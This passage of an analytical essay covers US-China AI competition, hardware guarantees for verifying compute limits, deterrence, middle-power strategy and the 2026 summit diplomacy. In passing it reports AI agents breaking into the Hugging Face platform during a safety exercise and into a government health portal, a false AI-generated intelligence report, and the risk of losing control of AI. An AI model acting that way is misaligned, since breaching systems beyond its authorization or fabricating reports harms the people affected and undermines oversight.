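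Better algorithms shorten these training times. If they cut the computing needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, a model that takes 10^27 operations today will take a 27th of that in three years. The same hidden site could then train it in about three and a half months. An agreement would have to keep lowering its computing limit, and inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller sites.

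Aarne and Petrie (2025) are less worried. In *Part III* of a series on hardware guarantees, they argue that the same algorithms also help whoever has the most chips, so the best models will stay in large, visible data centres, and their owners can use them to defend against weaker ones. That defence works against terrorists or small companies while the large projects continue. It works less well if both governments have halted those projects, because the best models then stop improving and a hidden project can overtake them.

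### Hardware that enforces limits

Aarne and Petrie propose a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, which places a second processor next to the AI chip inside a tamper-resistant case. This "guarantee processor" monitors the chip's work and can block anything that breaks a rule. It can also prove a claim about the work, for example that a training run stayed below a ceiling, without revealing the model.

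Enforcement would help with what Aarne and Petrie call the missing chips problem, in which a government reports that some chips were lost and secretly moves them to a hidden data centre. If the chips needed regularly renewed licences to work, other states could disable the missing ones by refusing to renew their licences.

The United States and China would both have to trust the device. One option is for each to make its own guarantee processor and put both in every unit. The unit would lock if the processors' outputs differed. Inspectors would also test a random sample of finished units. If 1,000 units were compromised, testing one in every thousand units would give inspectors a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. With 5,000 compromised units, the chance would be 99 per cent. A cheat who needed only one compromised unit to copy a model out of the system would probably escape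 this test.

Ansari argues that even if the hardware can be broken, it may be enough for tampering to leave evidence, as with nuclear inspections. But he cites an estimate that chips able to meter their own use would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. A takeoff could be over by then. States would also have to decide who controls the licences, since a country that can switch off another's chips has a powerful weapon.

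Stronger enforcement can make an agreement less stable. Suppose China secretly learns to remove the limits from its own chips. American chips would still be locked, so the United States would need time to respond even after discovering the breach. If the devices only verified compliance, the United States could resume work immediately. Aarne and Petrie therefore think an agreement based on verification would probably be more stable, unless a breach lasting only hours could be decisive.

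A simplified version of their model shows why the cheat's head start matters. Let the existing balance of power be worth 1 to each state, victory 1.5, and defeat or catastrophe nothing. If the first state to cheat has a 75 per cent chance of winning the race that follows, cheating is worth

0.75 × 1.5 × (1 − c)

where c is the chance of catastrophe. Cheating is worse than complying if c is above about 11 per cent. If a longer head start gives the cheat a 95 per cent chance of winning, c has to be above about 30 per cent. Faster detection therefore makes an agreement attractive to governments that are less afraid of catastrophe.

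### What arms control waited for

Cold War agreements mostly limited what each side could already check. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them from a distance. It allowed underground tests, because the United States and the Soviet Union couldn't agree on inspections to tell small explosions from earthquakes. In 1972 the two countries limited missile launchers, which satellites could count, but not the number of warheads on each missile. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* credits verification technology with making nuclear cooperation possible.

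The technology alone did not produce the 1963 treaty, which came a year after the Cuban missile crisis had given both governments a strong reason to negotiate. A similar shock over AI might leave little time to invent a method of inspection. According to IFP, an American think tank, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity to control the pace of automated AI research through international coordination. If limits on AI followed the Cold War pattern, the first would apply to large data centres and chip factories, and secret algorithmic research would remain the hardest to restrict.

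### A promise that has to survive victory

Even if these problems disappeared and each government could see everything the other was doing, the commitment problem would remain. The United States could watch China obey every rule until China gained a decisive advantage, and still have no assurance that China would obey them afterward. Aarne and Petrie leave this problem out of their model by assuming that an agreement preserves the balance of power for as long as both sides comply.

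**Shared control** is meant to keep either state from winning alone. Aarne and Petrie suggest a joint international project for all frontier AI, with inspections to ensure nobody runs another. They also suggest giving each bloc the power to disable much of the other's AI computing. They compare this to a less explosive version of MAIM, since a lagging state could use the threat to demand a slowdown or a share of the technology. A state that makes its own chips could still escape by building unlocked ones, but this would be slow enough for others to react. Shared control is the most direct answer to the commitment problem, and probably the hardest for a leader to accept. In a cryptographic version, several governments must approve a training run. Ansari considers this speculative. It has no prototype, and nobody has settled what happens when one government fails to respond.

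**Staged deployment** limits how much a state can gain by breaking any one promise. Suppose ten generations of AI each double capability, and neither state may use a new generation until both have it. A state that cheats at one stage gets twice its rival's capability, compared with about a thousand times if it cheats on a single agreement covering all ten. The method works only if each stage lasts longer than it takes to detect cheating and respond, so it suits a slow takeoff much better than a fast one. A chip could in principle block a new model until other states had received a copy, but Aarne and Petrie think this would be difficult without a trusted third party.

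**Benefit sharing** is a weak assurance if the benefits are future payments, because the winner can stop paying. A copy of the model is a stronger one. Aarne and Petrie describe a system in which a state could run the leader's model privately on its own chips and the leader could not take it back. The chips would also prevent the recipient from copying the model elsewhere or removing its safeguards. But equal access to a model doesn't mean equal power, because a country with five times as many chips can run five times as many copies and use them to develop the next model, which it may decide not to share.

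**AI-assisted commitments** would train a state's AI systems to keep its promises. Delaney proposes models that refuse to help overthrow foreign governments. Aarne and Petrie suggest that military drones might be trained to defend territory but not to attack, though they class this among their most speculative ideas. A government relying on such a promise would need to confirm that the training had worked, that nobody could later undo it, and that the system understood "defence" the same way its neighbours did. If the other state's AI were misaligned, its government could not keep the promise even if it meant to.

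A broader promise not to develop anything that would undermine nuclear deterrence would be even harder to check. A treaty can ban known types of missile defence, but a superintelligence might invent something nobody had thought to ban. Other states might therefore have to monitor the leader's entire research system. This would be very intrusive, though it could be more feasible if AI running on verifiable chips did most of the research.

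Aarne and Petrie expect a leader to prefer promising to respect its rivals' sovereignty while keeping its technological advantage, and a laggard to prefer limits or sharing that stop that advantage from growing. The laggard has the best chance of getting those terms while its existing military and economic power still gives it leverage.

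## What changes with more than two powers

If several laggards bargained together, they might win better terms from the leader than any of them could get alone. Most models of an AI race leave this out because they have only two players. They also leave out some dangers of having two rivals. The rivals might join forces, and a state that is attacked may not know which of them did it.

### Three powers of equal strength

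Suppose that three states each have 100 units of military power. Each can match either rival, but it faces 200 if the other two combine. If one state doubles its own forces to 200, it is safe, but each of the others now faces 300. No distribution of forces can satisfy all three. If x, y and z are their forces and each must at least equal the sum of the other two, adding up the three requirements gives

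x + y + z ≥ 2(x + y + z)

which is possible only if nobody has any forces at all.

The United States, Russia and China are close to facing this problem with their nuclear arsenals. In 2022 the Pentagon projected that China would have at least 1,500 warheads by 2035, close to the 1,550 that the New START treaty allowed the United States and Russia to deploy. In the Hudson Institute's *The New Nuclear Age*, Andrew Krepinevich argues that American planners who wanted parity with both rivals combined would ask for 3,100 warheads. Russian planners would probably want the same, and China would be unlikely to give up the parity it had just gained. The United States would also need more warheads that could survive a first strike. If it takes 400 to destroy a country as a functioning society, 800 would have to survive for the United States to retaliate against China and still deter Russia.

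Lieber and Press examine this second difficulty, known as the "third man in" problem, in the Atlantic Council's *US Strategy and Force Posture for an Era of Nuclear Tripolarity* (2023). They consider a joint Russian and Chinese first strike very unlikely. But the United States might hesitate to retaliate against one country if that left it exposed to the other, and both would know this. They propose that the United States threaten to answer an all-out attack on its homeland by striking cities. About 100 surviving warheads for each rival would then be enough, whereas the current policy of aiming only at military targets requires more warheads whenever a rival builds more missile silos. The proposal openly threatens civilians, but Lieber and Press argue that the current plans would kill millions of them anyway, because many military targets are in cities.

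A state therefore doesn't need to match its rivals combined if it is sure it can retaliate against each of them. This may not hold for AI, which has no known equivalent of the hidden submarine. Coalitions may also matter more with AI, because two programmes that merge can pull away from a third, whereas a second hostile arsenal adds little to the threat from one that could already destroy the country. If three states have equal numbers of chips and two pool theirs, the pair has twice the computing power of the third. With λ at 0.6, as in the earlier example, the pair's software would improve about 1.5 times as fast from the same level.

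A third power can also discourage attacks. Suppose the United States is three months ahead of China and nine months ahead of a third power. If the United States and China set each other back by a year, the third power takes the lead. Krepinevich sees a similar restraint among nuclear powers, since an attacker uses up weapons it needs against the third power. But he thinks this restraint may fail in a crisis. A government that expects an attack has to choose between attacking first and being attacked, and if it waits, it may end up weakened and facing two enemies.

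Krepinevich adds that arms control can create new rivals. India or Pakistan might see great-power status as attainable if the limit were 1,550 warheads, but not if it were 6,000. A pause in AI development could have the same effect, because other countries would catch up while the leaders stood still. The longer an agreement between Washington and Beijing lasted, the more countries it might have to include.

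### Restraint, enforcement and blame

Each additional rival makes a pause harder to trust. In the stag hunt that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe, a state should hold back if it is more than one-third confident that its rival will too. If a single defector would ruin the pause and rivals decide independently, the state needs about 58 per cent confidence in each of two rivals, or 76 per cent in each of four. A state that keeps racing can also gain from the others' restraint.

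Enforcement also has a free-rider problem. Suppose that stopping a dangerous project is worth 60 to each of three threatened states, but that whichever state acts will suffer retaliation that does 80 in harm. No state will act alone, although stopping the project is worth 180 to the three together. If they share the harm equally, each loses about 27 and gains 60, but each would still prefer to leave the job to the other two.

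Sabotage is harder to attribute when there are more than two powers. Suppose a data centre fails and analysts put the chance of an accident at 30 per cent. With one rival, there is a 70 per cent chance that the rival did it. With two equally likely suspects, the chance is 35 per cent for each, so retaliating against either would probably punish an innocent state. A third power that wanted to weaken both superpowers could exploit this by attacking one and letting it blame the other. As Hendrycks and Khoja argue, the expectation that a project will fail can deter a state from pursuing it, whoever would cause the failure, but deterrence by punishment depends on identifying the saboteur.

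### The Vassal's Wager

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) considers what states would do if no international agreement prevented dangerous AI. It assumes that once AI has automated the main bottlenecks in AI research, the best AI also improves fastest, so the leader's advantage can only grow. Superpowers therefore race until one of three things happens: one superpower achieves lasting dominance, a laggard starts a war to prevent this, or humans lose control of the AI. War is more likely if progress is predictable or easy to observe, because laggards can then see when they have their last chance to stop the leader. Advocates of MAIM, by contrast, want visibility so that rivals can be kept from reaching that point.

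The forecast is much less definite if AI stalls before it can automate research, because no single factor would decide the outcome. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* warns that weaker AI could still undermine nuclear deterrence, concentrate power through automation and help manipulate voters. Middle powers would also lose diplomatic leverage if American or Chinese companies automated large parts of their economies.

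In a race, middle powers have few good options. Some could delay a superpower by withholding chips or equipment, but the superpowers would probably have their own supply chains within a handful of years. A few have nuclear weapons, but their red lines would be "hazy and terminal", because the trigger would be unclear and they could not carry out the threat in stages. They may resort to what the paper calls the Vassal's Wager, which means allying with one superpower and hoping that it wins. For the wager to succeed, the superpower must develop superintelligence first, keep control of it, avoid a major war, and then respect its ally's sovereignty, which the ally would have no means to enforce. Even if each of these four conditions had an 80 per cent chance of holding once the earlier ones had, the wager would succeed only 41 per cent of the time.

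The wager may still be a good one. A major war or an uncontrolled superintelligence could ruin a neutral country too, so a government deciding whether to ally should mainly compare how the winner would treat allies, neutrals and enemies. The model's claim that a lead can only grow is disputable, since it depends on how much followers can copy and whether computing power continues to limit research.

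An ally might be able to get more than a promise from its patron. It could ask for the assurances that rivals might seek from each other, such as AI trained to respect their sovereignty or a copy of every frontier model, and also ask to see and veto the instructions that its patron gives to a superintelligence. The ally would need its own AI experts to check any of this, which is a reason to fund an AI safety institute even in a country with no frontier laboratory. It would also need to bargain early, because once the likely winner is obvious, other countries will rush to join it and the winner will have less need of any one of them. Countries too committed to the losing side to switch may instead try to slow the winner down.

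### What middle powers control

A country's bargaining power depends on how much damage it can do by withholding something and how soon the other side can replace it.

| Asset | Examples of holders | Possible use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking equipment | Netherlands | Delay new chip factories | Does little about machines already delivered |
| Chip fabrication and memory | Taiwan, South Korea | Delay new data centres | Chips already sold keep working |
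| Energy and minerals | Gulf states, Kazakhstan | Attract data centres and investment | Other countries can offer the same |
| Capital | Gulf states | Buy access to models or a share in projects | American companies can find other investors |
| Talent | Europe, India | Staff evaluation bodies or a joint laboratory | Researchers can move to the United States |
| Markets | European Union, India, Japan | Admit only models that pass safety tests | Lost sales matter less to a state that expects to dominate |

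The value of these assets also depends on how AI develops. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) distinguishes four possible futures by how fast the frontier advances and by the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and cheap or open alternatives. If progress is fast and the gap is large, the United States will have the means and the motive to restrict access. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign access to its Mythos and Fable models, less than two weeks after Anthropic had extended Mythos to partners in fifteen countries. It later lifted the restriction. The paper concludes that supply-chain leverage is useful in almost every future, and most useful in those most dangerous for middle powers.

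That leverage may come too late in a fast takeoff. If the leader's stock of chips doubles every year, a cut-off six months before the end of takeoff leaves it with about 29 per cent fewer chips than it would otherwise have had. A cut-off three years before the end would leave it with 88 per cent fewer if it found no other supplier, but three years may be long enough to find one. Chipmaking states therefore have the most influence in the years before takeoff, when their customers have no substitute and the danger still looks remote.

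### A multipolar market without a multipolar frontier

In *The AI Balance of Power*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, Adam Segal describes today's AI world as bipolar. In May 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's GPU cluster performance, a measure of the computing power used to train and run AI. China had 15 per cent, leaving about 10 per cent for all other countries combined. Segal expects the gap to widen if frontier models keep needing enormous amounts of money and energy, and if AI begins to improve itself.

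In a 2026 paper, Chatham House, a British think tank, nevertheless says that the AI industry may become multipolar. Rising defence budgets are helping AI companies in countries such as South Korea, Israel and Ukraine. American technology companies are working more closely with their government, which makes foreign customers wary of depending on them, and many governments want more control over the technology they use. If investors lose faith in expensive frontier models, attention may also move to cheaper, open ones. Chatham House separates the race to the frontier from the races to spread AI through the economy and to find applications for it. Smaller countries have a better chance in the last two.

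AI sales could spread across many countries while the most advanced capabilities become concentrated in one. For example, ten countries might each have a tenth of the world's AI sales, mostly from adapted open models, while one American laboratory keeps a better model for its own research. The ten countries would have real independence if that model were only slightly better than the open ones. If it could design new weapons or disable foreign networks, however, their sales would give them income but little protection.

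Sovereign AI programmes, which aim to give a country control over the AI it relies on, can therefore succeed commercially without changing the military balance. Not all of them aim for self-sufficiency. The United Arab Emirates has used its money, energy and location to secure privileged access to American models and data centres. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) calls the country a valued partner rather than a vassal. But Washington can withdraw access quickly, even from its partners, as the events of June showed.

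### Acting as a bloc

*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, the sequel to *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, proposes a coalition to stop any state from building superintelligence. The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20 per cent of both world output and world population. Members would restrict trade in AI hardware, software and services with outsiders and jointly penalise each breach of a red line. This addresses the free-rider problem, because no single member would have to act first or take all the retaliation. The coalition would eventually aim to make each superpower fear that the other would join first. But the paper acknowledges that even complete economic isolation may not stop a superpower that thinks total victory is close.

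Multi-sovereign deterrence would extend MAIM to smaller states. An international body would hold most frontier computing power at a few remote, monitored sites, and a vote by perhaps 30 per cent of its members could switch off a dangerous project. As a last resort, any capable state could attack the site. France and Britain would help start this process by announcing deliberately ambiguous thresholds for intervention, even against the United States. Intervention would begin with market restrictions, which answers the complaint that nuclear threats are all or nothing. The proposal's author is unsure whether it would do more good than harm.

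The voting rule makes mistaken interventions less likely than letting each state strike alone. Suppose ten states each have an independent 5 per cent chance a year of wrongly deciding to intervene. If any one of them can act, the chance of a mistaken intervention is about 40 per cent a year. If three must agree, it is about 1 per cent. The advantage shrinks if they all rely on the same misleading intelligence.

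A third option is for middle powers to build frontier AI themselves. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment estimates that this would cost about $500 billion over four years, according to Reed's summary of an interview with him. That is $125 billion a year, compared with the more than $300 billion that large American technology companies spent on AI infrastructure in 2025. Leicht proposes a joint organization run like a private AI company, with as little political interference as possible. *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* describes how the United States might retaliate with tariffs or by blocking chip exports. The middle powers would have to threaten to withhold their own supplies to the chip industry, such as ASML's machines.

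Forethought's *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced* advises against such a project because catching up would be too hard. It recommends securing access to American AI, building factories and robots that make AI more productive, and keeping nuclear forces that can retaliate. Producers of general-purpose technologies often capture only a small share of the gains, so countries that only use AI could still become much richer. This depends on keeping access to AI, which Leicht doubts they can do.

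### When third powers calm or inflame a rivalry

The strongest argument for involving third powers is that they can do things the United States and China can't do for each other. A country that both trust could host inspectors or test models, and the Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) recommends that researchers develop this role. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr, in a commentary that PYMNTS summarises, suggest that middle powers admit AI models to their combined markets only after safety tests and independent audits. A joint frontier project would also leave fewer countries dependent on whichever superpower won. Countries have shown some interest in coordinating. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (October 2026) reported that 20 countries and the European Union, led by Norway and Finland, had called for measures to control frontier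 models.

A small shift in third powers' allegiance can also decide which bloc leads. If one bloc has 45 per cent of the world's computing power, the other has 35 and an uncommitted group has 20, the group can put either bloc ahead by joining it. Each superpower then has reason to court the group, threaten it or act before it chooses. The United States and China are already building blocs. Business Standard reports that Kazakhstan has joined both the American-led Pax Silica, which covers AI supply chains, and China's World AI Cooperation Organisation, but the US State Department has said that trusted partners can't also support a competing vision. In November 2026 nine countries, including Japan, South Korea and Britain, signed a supply-chain declaration with the United States. Anews reports that the Netherlands was expected to follow. As the countries with the most leverage over chips take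 sides, they become less plausible as neutral mediators.

Misjudgement is another danger. In *The Awareness Gap*, Leicht argues that middle powers underestimate the speed and scope of AI progress and are damaging their own positions as a result. A government that recognises this progress late may make a sudden threat that neither superpower has planned for.

Third powers are most likely to stabilise the rivalry if takeoff is slow, they act together, and both superpowers still need what they supply. They are more likely to destabilise it if takeoff is fast and each makes its own threats or deals. The outcome also depends heavily on what the superpowers think they are competing for. If they want customers, they have reason to share their models widely. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* points out that if they expect a decisive military advantage, they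 will guard their best models from third countries as well as from each other. Staying neutral may then mean doing without frontier AI.

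## What the United States and China are doing

American leaders often describe AI as a contest with a single winner, while Chinese officials talk more about putting it to use. Neither government's actions quite match what its officials say.

### Whether Washington is racing

In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for "a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The Trump administration has since said it wants "global AI dominance", and Rendall and colleagues quote the President's statement that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Just before the Beijing summit of May 2026, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Los Angeles Times that almost no American policymakers supported formal talks with China on AI governance, because they thought the winner would take all.

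A government that fully believed this would keep advanced chips away from its rival. The United States has instead loosened its export controls several times and licenses sales of the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, to China. Rendall and colleagues conclude that Washington has not consistently behaved as if it were racing. They also have not yet seen secrecy and technology controls like those of the nuclear arms race.

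The Trump administration has been divided over selling American chips to China. According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favoured the sales, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more hawkish. In November, Trump said he wanted China to get only "older chips". He said he would also accept China getting none, but that it would then make its own.

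The word "race" describes American companies better than it describes their government. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta are all trying to be first to AGI, and the government mostly helps by keeping regulation light and encouraging them to build data centres.

### Whether Beijing is racing

China's latest five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights of science and technology development", War on the Rocks (2026) notes. The phrase is competitive but does not mention superintelligence. Scott Kennedy, another analyst at Mehta's think tank, says that the Chinese see several races instead of one and care most about spreading AI through manufacturing, robotics and the rest of the economy. China also formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July, Asia Times (2026) reports.

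The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh goes further, arguing that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues largely agree. They point out that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, and that groups with inside information and something to gain have exaggerated foreign threats before. They think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, but might start racing if it came to believe that America was.

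Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under President Biden, told the Los Angeles Times that China had not chosen to fall behind. The heads of its top laboratories have complained publicly that they lack computing power, and some have said they may never catch up. They also have much less money. In May Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment put OpenAI's value at around $800 billion, compared with about $20 billion for leading publicly traded Chinese AI companies. In April the White House accused Chinese actors of distilling American models on an industrial scale, though it did not say that Beijing had approved this.

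This evidence shows that Chinese laboratories want to reach the frontier, but not that the Chinese leadership has made superintelligence a national goal. Sheehan says some people in the American AI community wonder whether the talk of applications hides an AGI programme "in the mountains somewhere", but he gives no evidence that it does.

The effect of tighter American chip controls depends on whether China is holding back by choice or for lack of chips. If by choice, tighter controls are not needed to prevent a race and could help start one. If for lack of chips, the controls may be keeping China out of the race, and it will probably join once its own chips are good enough. Bessent says Chinese buyers have ordered few H200s because China is trying to build its own supply, though he thinks it is probably many years behind. A government desperate to reach superintelligence first would presumably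 want every chip it could get now, while one preparing for a long competition might accept a delay to avoid depending on its rival.

### From Geneva to Beijing

Presidents Biden and Xi discussed the dangers of AI at a summit in California in 2023 and authorised their officials to continue the talks. Those talks, held in Geneva in 2024, went badly. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon changed the subject to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, says Chinese officials tend to see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap.

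That November, in Peru, Biden and Xi agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This requires a person to make the final decision, but AI may still analyse warnings of an attack or suggest how to respond. The agreement is therefore narrower than the Los Angeles Times's description of it as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control. War on the Rocks considers those remaining uses dangerous too, because a system might favour escalation or report a threat that doesn't exist. It says that a false, AI-generated intelligence report nearly led to war between the United States and China in the spring of 2026, during the American military operation against Iran.

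Sullivan advised the incoming Trump administration to continue the talks, but it did not seem very interested. It changed its mind after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The model's ability to break into computer systems alarmed both governments, and before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, officials quietly explored reviving the idea of an emergency channel. As with the nuclear test ban of 1963, the two sides became more willing to negotiate after a scare.

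According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the Beijing summit, the two presidents agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". The phrase covers trade and diplomacy as well as security, and it does not commit either side to remove incentives to strike first or build up arms. The South China Morning Post (2026) reported a more specific result, a formal dialogue between the two governments on AI. China's foreign ministry confirmed the dialogue two days after the White House published the fact sheet.

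### The September agreement

Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the first session of the dialogue in New York in September, just before Xi visited Washington. On the day of Xi's White House talks, Trump still seemed to want nothing beyond the dialogue. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) quotes his statement that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Xi publicly urged safeguards.

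Two days later the governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents. They also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Their accounts of the AI agreement were similar, except that the White House wrote "SI" where the Chinese foreign ministry wrote "AI".

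Neither account defines an incident. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor who asks whether a stolen model or a market crash would count, and who would answer on each side. The case for a channel is clearest when an AI system does something its owners did not intend. In July, hundreds of agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If such an agent entered a Chinese power company's network, Beijing might mistake the intrusion for an American attack.

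A government has to learn of an incident before it can warn a rival. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each country would first need rules requiring its AI companies to report serious incidents. The two countries would then have to agree on when to notify each other, and they would need technical staff to do it. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state television, suggests that they should also agree on deadlines and on what happens if one side fails to report.

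A channel like this would be less useful after sabotage. A government that had secretly damaged a rival's data centre could use the channel to deny it, or to claim that one of its AI systems had acted without authorization, so the victim would still need its own evidence.

### Chip rules and the Shenzhen meeting

Competition continued between the summits. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. Chinese companies had been able to use overseas data centres to rent chips they could not legally import. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures the next day. One possible countermeasure was to restrict mineral exports, since China's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was about to expire (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*).

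Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account reproduced in Global Times (2026), Xi called for more coordination against AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. The account did not mention the new chip rules. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* adds that it was still unclear what the incident channel would cover and how it would work.

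Bessent gave the most specific American account the next day. He said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act on its own in major military actions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also quotes a weaker version from the same interview, that no major military operation should begin unless a human is involved. Under that version, a person could order an attack and let AI choose every target. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks.

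Trump went further than Bessent in one respect. In Shenzhen he said that he and Xi thought it would be good to have at least minimal safeguards. When a reporter asked what that meant, he replied that they had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. Back in Washington he announced that the two countries would establish "joint guardrails", but KJZZ reports that he did not say what they would contain or when negotiations would take place. The announcement departs from his position in September, but so far it is only a statement of intent.

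The two governments scheduled the next session of the dialogue for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Bessent had said he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. There is no public confirmation yet that the session took place, or account of what it achieved. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Their agenda also includes a trade truce that expires on 10 January.

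### Confidence-building instead of arms control

War on the Rocks classifies the September agreement as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary, non-binding step that helps rivals communicate and makes them more transparent to each other. An arms control agreement would restrict what they could build or do, usually with some way to verify compliance. The dialogue and the incident channel include neither restrictions nor verification, and they do not change the balance of AI power.

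| Step | In both governments' written statements? | What it restricts | How the other side can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear use (2024) | Yes | Leaving the decision to AI | No method announced |
| AI dialogue (2026) | Yes | Nothing | Not applicable |
| Incident channel (2026) | Yes, without details | Nothing | Not applicable |
| Human involvement in military decisions (2026) | No | Major military action by AI alone | No method announced |
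| "Joint guardrails" (2026) | No | Not yet defined | No method announced |

The Cold War precedent is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. The United States used it during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 to keep the Soviet Union from misreading its actions. In 1987 the superpowers added centres for exchanging information about nuclear risks, and in 2013 the United States and Russia extended the centres' role to cyber crises. President Obama used the hotline in October 2016 to warn President Putin about interference in the American election.

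These measures gave leaders a way to explain themselves quickly. They did not limit weapons, and the Soviet nuclear arsenal grew roughly tenfold between 1963 and the mid-1980s. States can easily abandon them. In 2023, after invading Ukraine, Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European confidence-building agreement. War on the Rocks warns that negotiating such measures can become an end in itself, but adds that a rival's departure from agreed behaviour may at least give early warning.

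For AI, the same kind of measure could help clear up the false alarms that worry critics of MAIM, but neither government has agreed to inspections that would let them check each other's answers. A hotline would also do little for a state that correctly believes its rival is about to gain a decisive advantage, because it has no misunderstanding to correct.

According to War on the Rocks, real arms control is unlikely soon. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026, and the great powers show little interest in replacing it. AI is harder to restrict than missiles because it has so many civilian uses and because neither side knows how much military advantage it would give up.

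### Signs of sabotage

In the published accounts of the 2026 summits, neither government threatens to sabotage the other's AI projects or says it fears such an attack. The United States complains about distillation, espionage and Chinese models that Bessent says hackers are using in cyberattacks. China complains mainly about export controls.

The absence of public threats is weak evidence about covert action, which governments would keep secret. It is stronger evidence that MAIM does not yet exist in the form "Superintelligence Strategy" recommends, in which each side explains what it would not tolerate and how it would respond. A threat can deter a state only if that state knows about it. The two governments could have exchanged warnings in private, but nothing they have said in public suggests that they did.

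Chip controls, like some sabotage, aim to slow a rival down, but they carry much less risk of war because they are legal under American law, public and easy to reverse. China's reaction has been mild for a state that supposedly sees American AI as a threat to its survival. Two days after the November rules, Xi went to the airport to welcome Trump, which he had not done for any other foreign leader since taking power in 2012. Perhaps China is hiding its alarm while it builds its own chips, but the simpler explanation is that it treats AI as one of several important disputes to manage, along with Taiwan and tariffs.

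### What the rivals have been willing to accept

So far the two governments have accepted measures that do not slow either country's progress in AI. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that they would work together against shared risks while competing for supremacy. After Shenzhen he added that American laboratories must keep their lead.

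Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump is more willing to hold the talks because he is confident that America is ahead. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations told a panel that cooperation is harder because China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Both views give reason to doubt that parity will lead to agreement, although neither rules out a bargain between rivals who had given up on winning.

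McGuire suspects that September's modest results were close to the most the relationship would allow. Chan calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". The record since 2024 supports both views, since nothing the two countries have agreed would require either to stop, slow down or even disclose a training run. But they went from failed talks to a regular dialogue in about two years, and alarm over a single model did much to restart the talks, so another shock could lead to further agreement.
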